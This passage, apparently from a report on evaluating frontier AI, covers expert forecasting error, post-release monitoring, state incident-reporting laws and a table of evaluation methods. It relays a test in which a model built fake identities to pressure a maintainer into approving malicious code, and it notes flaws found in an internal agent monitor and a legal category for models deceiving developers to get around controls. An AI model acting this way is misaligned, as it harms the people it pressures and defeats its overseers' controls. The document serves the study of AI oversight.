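| Would the agents find anything of interest to the original authors? | 60% chance (median) | Yes, minor findings |
| Would they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Would they get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |

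The coauthors judged the agents' research ability fairly well but badly underestimated their engineering ability. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the forecasters instead expected too much from people with AI. Because experts can err in either direction, an evaluator can't correct their estimates by raising or lowering them all.

Adding more experts helps less than one might hope, because they read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If a single expert's typical error is $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the typical error of an average of $n$ experts is

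$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of 12 experts reduces the error by 26%, and averaging 100 reduces it by only 29%. Choosing experts from different fields, who are less likely to overlook the same things, may help more than adding experts.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR doubted even the lower figures. It criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey, citing how the company had framed the questions and how hard it generally is to get accurate answers to them.

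Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls this October, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa warns that this doesn't mean the company's models are improving 12 times faster. Cotra thinks the two figures could be consistent. In Cotra's simple model, progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress now takes about ten times as much labour. The agreement between an informal poll and a rough model is interesting, but it is weak evidence.

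### Waiting for evidence after release

Once a model is in use, a developer can monitor what people do with it. Monitoring covers real customers, long periods and events too rare for any test to catch. If one conversation in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of including one, while a product with ten million conversations a day will have about 100 daily.

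Dangerous conversations are hard to find among millions of harmless ones. If 100 out of 10 million conversations a day were dangerous, a filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. People would have to investigate more than 100 flagged conversations for each dangerous one. The monitoring system itself can also have vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found some in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

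Incidents can reveal combinations of abilities that evaluators test separately. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion would normally miss this combination, because the hacking test has no person to pressure and the persuasion test has no malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

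Two state laws require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report them. Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation.

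Much depends on what counts as an incident. California's law lists four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

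Only the last of these can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. The models that attacked real systems during tests in 2026 injured nobody, so the law would have required a report only if they also deceived their developers in this way.

Even a prompt report may come too late. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to complete AISI's hardest simulated network. At that speed, an attacker could complete four such attacks in a row within New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, and 23 within California's 15-day deadline. A pathogen also keeps spreading after the developer has blocked the person who made it. Monitoring is better suited to harm that develops slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot.

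Monitoring after release also misses the period when only the developer has the model. If AI is speeding up research, a model may have helped build its successor before the public sees either. SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But developers make those assessments themselves, and an outside check would still need the kind of access METR had.

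### Matching methods to omissions

For each omitted task, the table lists the most direct test, a cheaper check, and what would remain unknown after both.

| Omitted task | Most direct method | Cheaper check | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with other parties | An open-world evaluation with real customers or colleagues | Simulated users, once evaluators have compared them with people | How large groups of strangers' agents behave |
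| Results that come late | Monitoring or trials that last months or years | An early measurement that has predicted later results | Long-term effects of the newest models |
| Physical action | An uplift trial in a laboratory | Written tests, once evaluators have compared them with laboratory results | Whether skill at safe procedures carries over to dangerous ones |
| Persuading real people | A trial with consenting adults, including follow-up | A model as judge, once evaluators have compared it with people | Effects on people who can't consent, and serious harm |
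| Research judgement | An open-world evaluation that experts grade | Structured expert estimates | How much AI contributes inside companies that redact the evidence |
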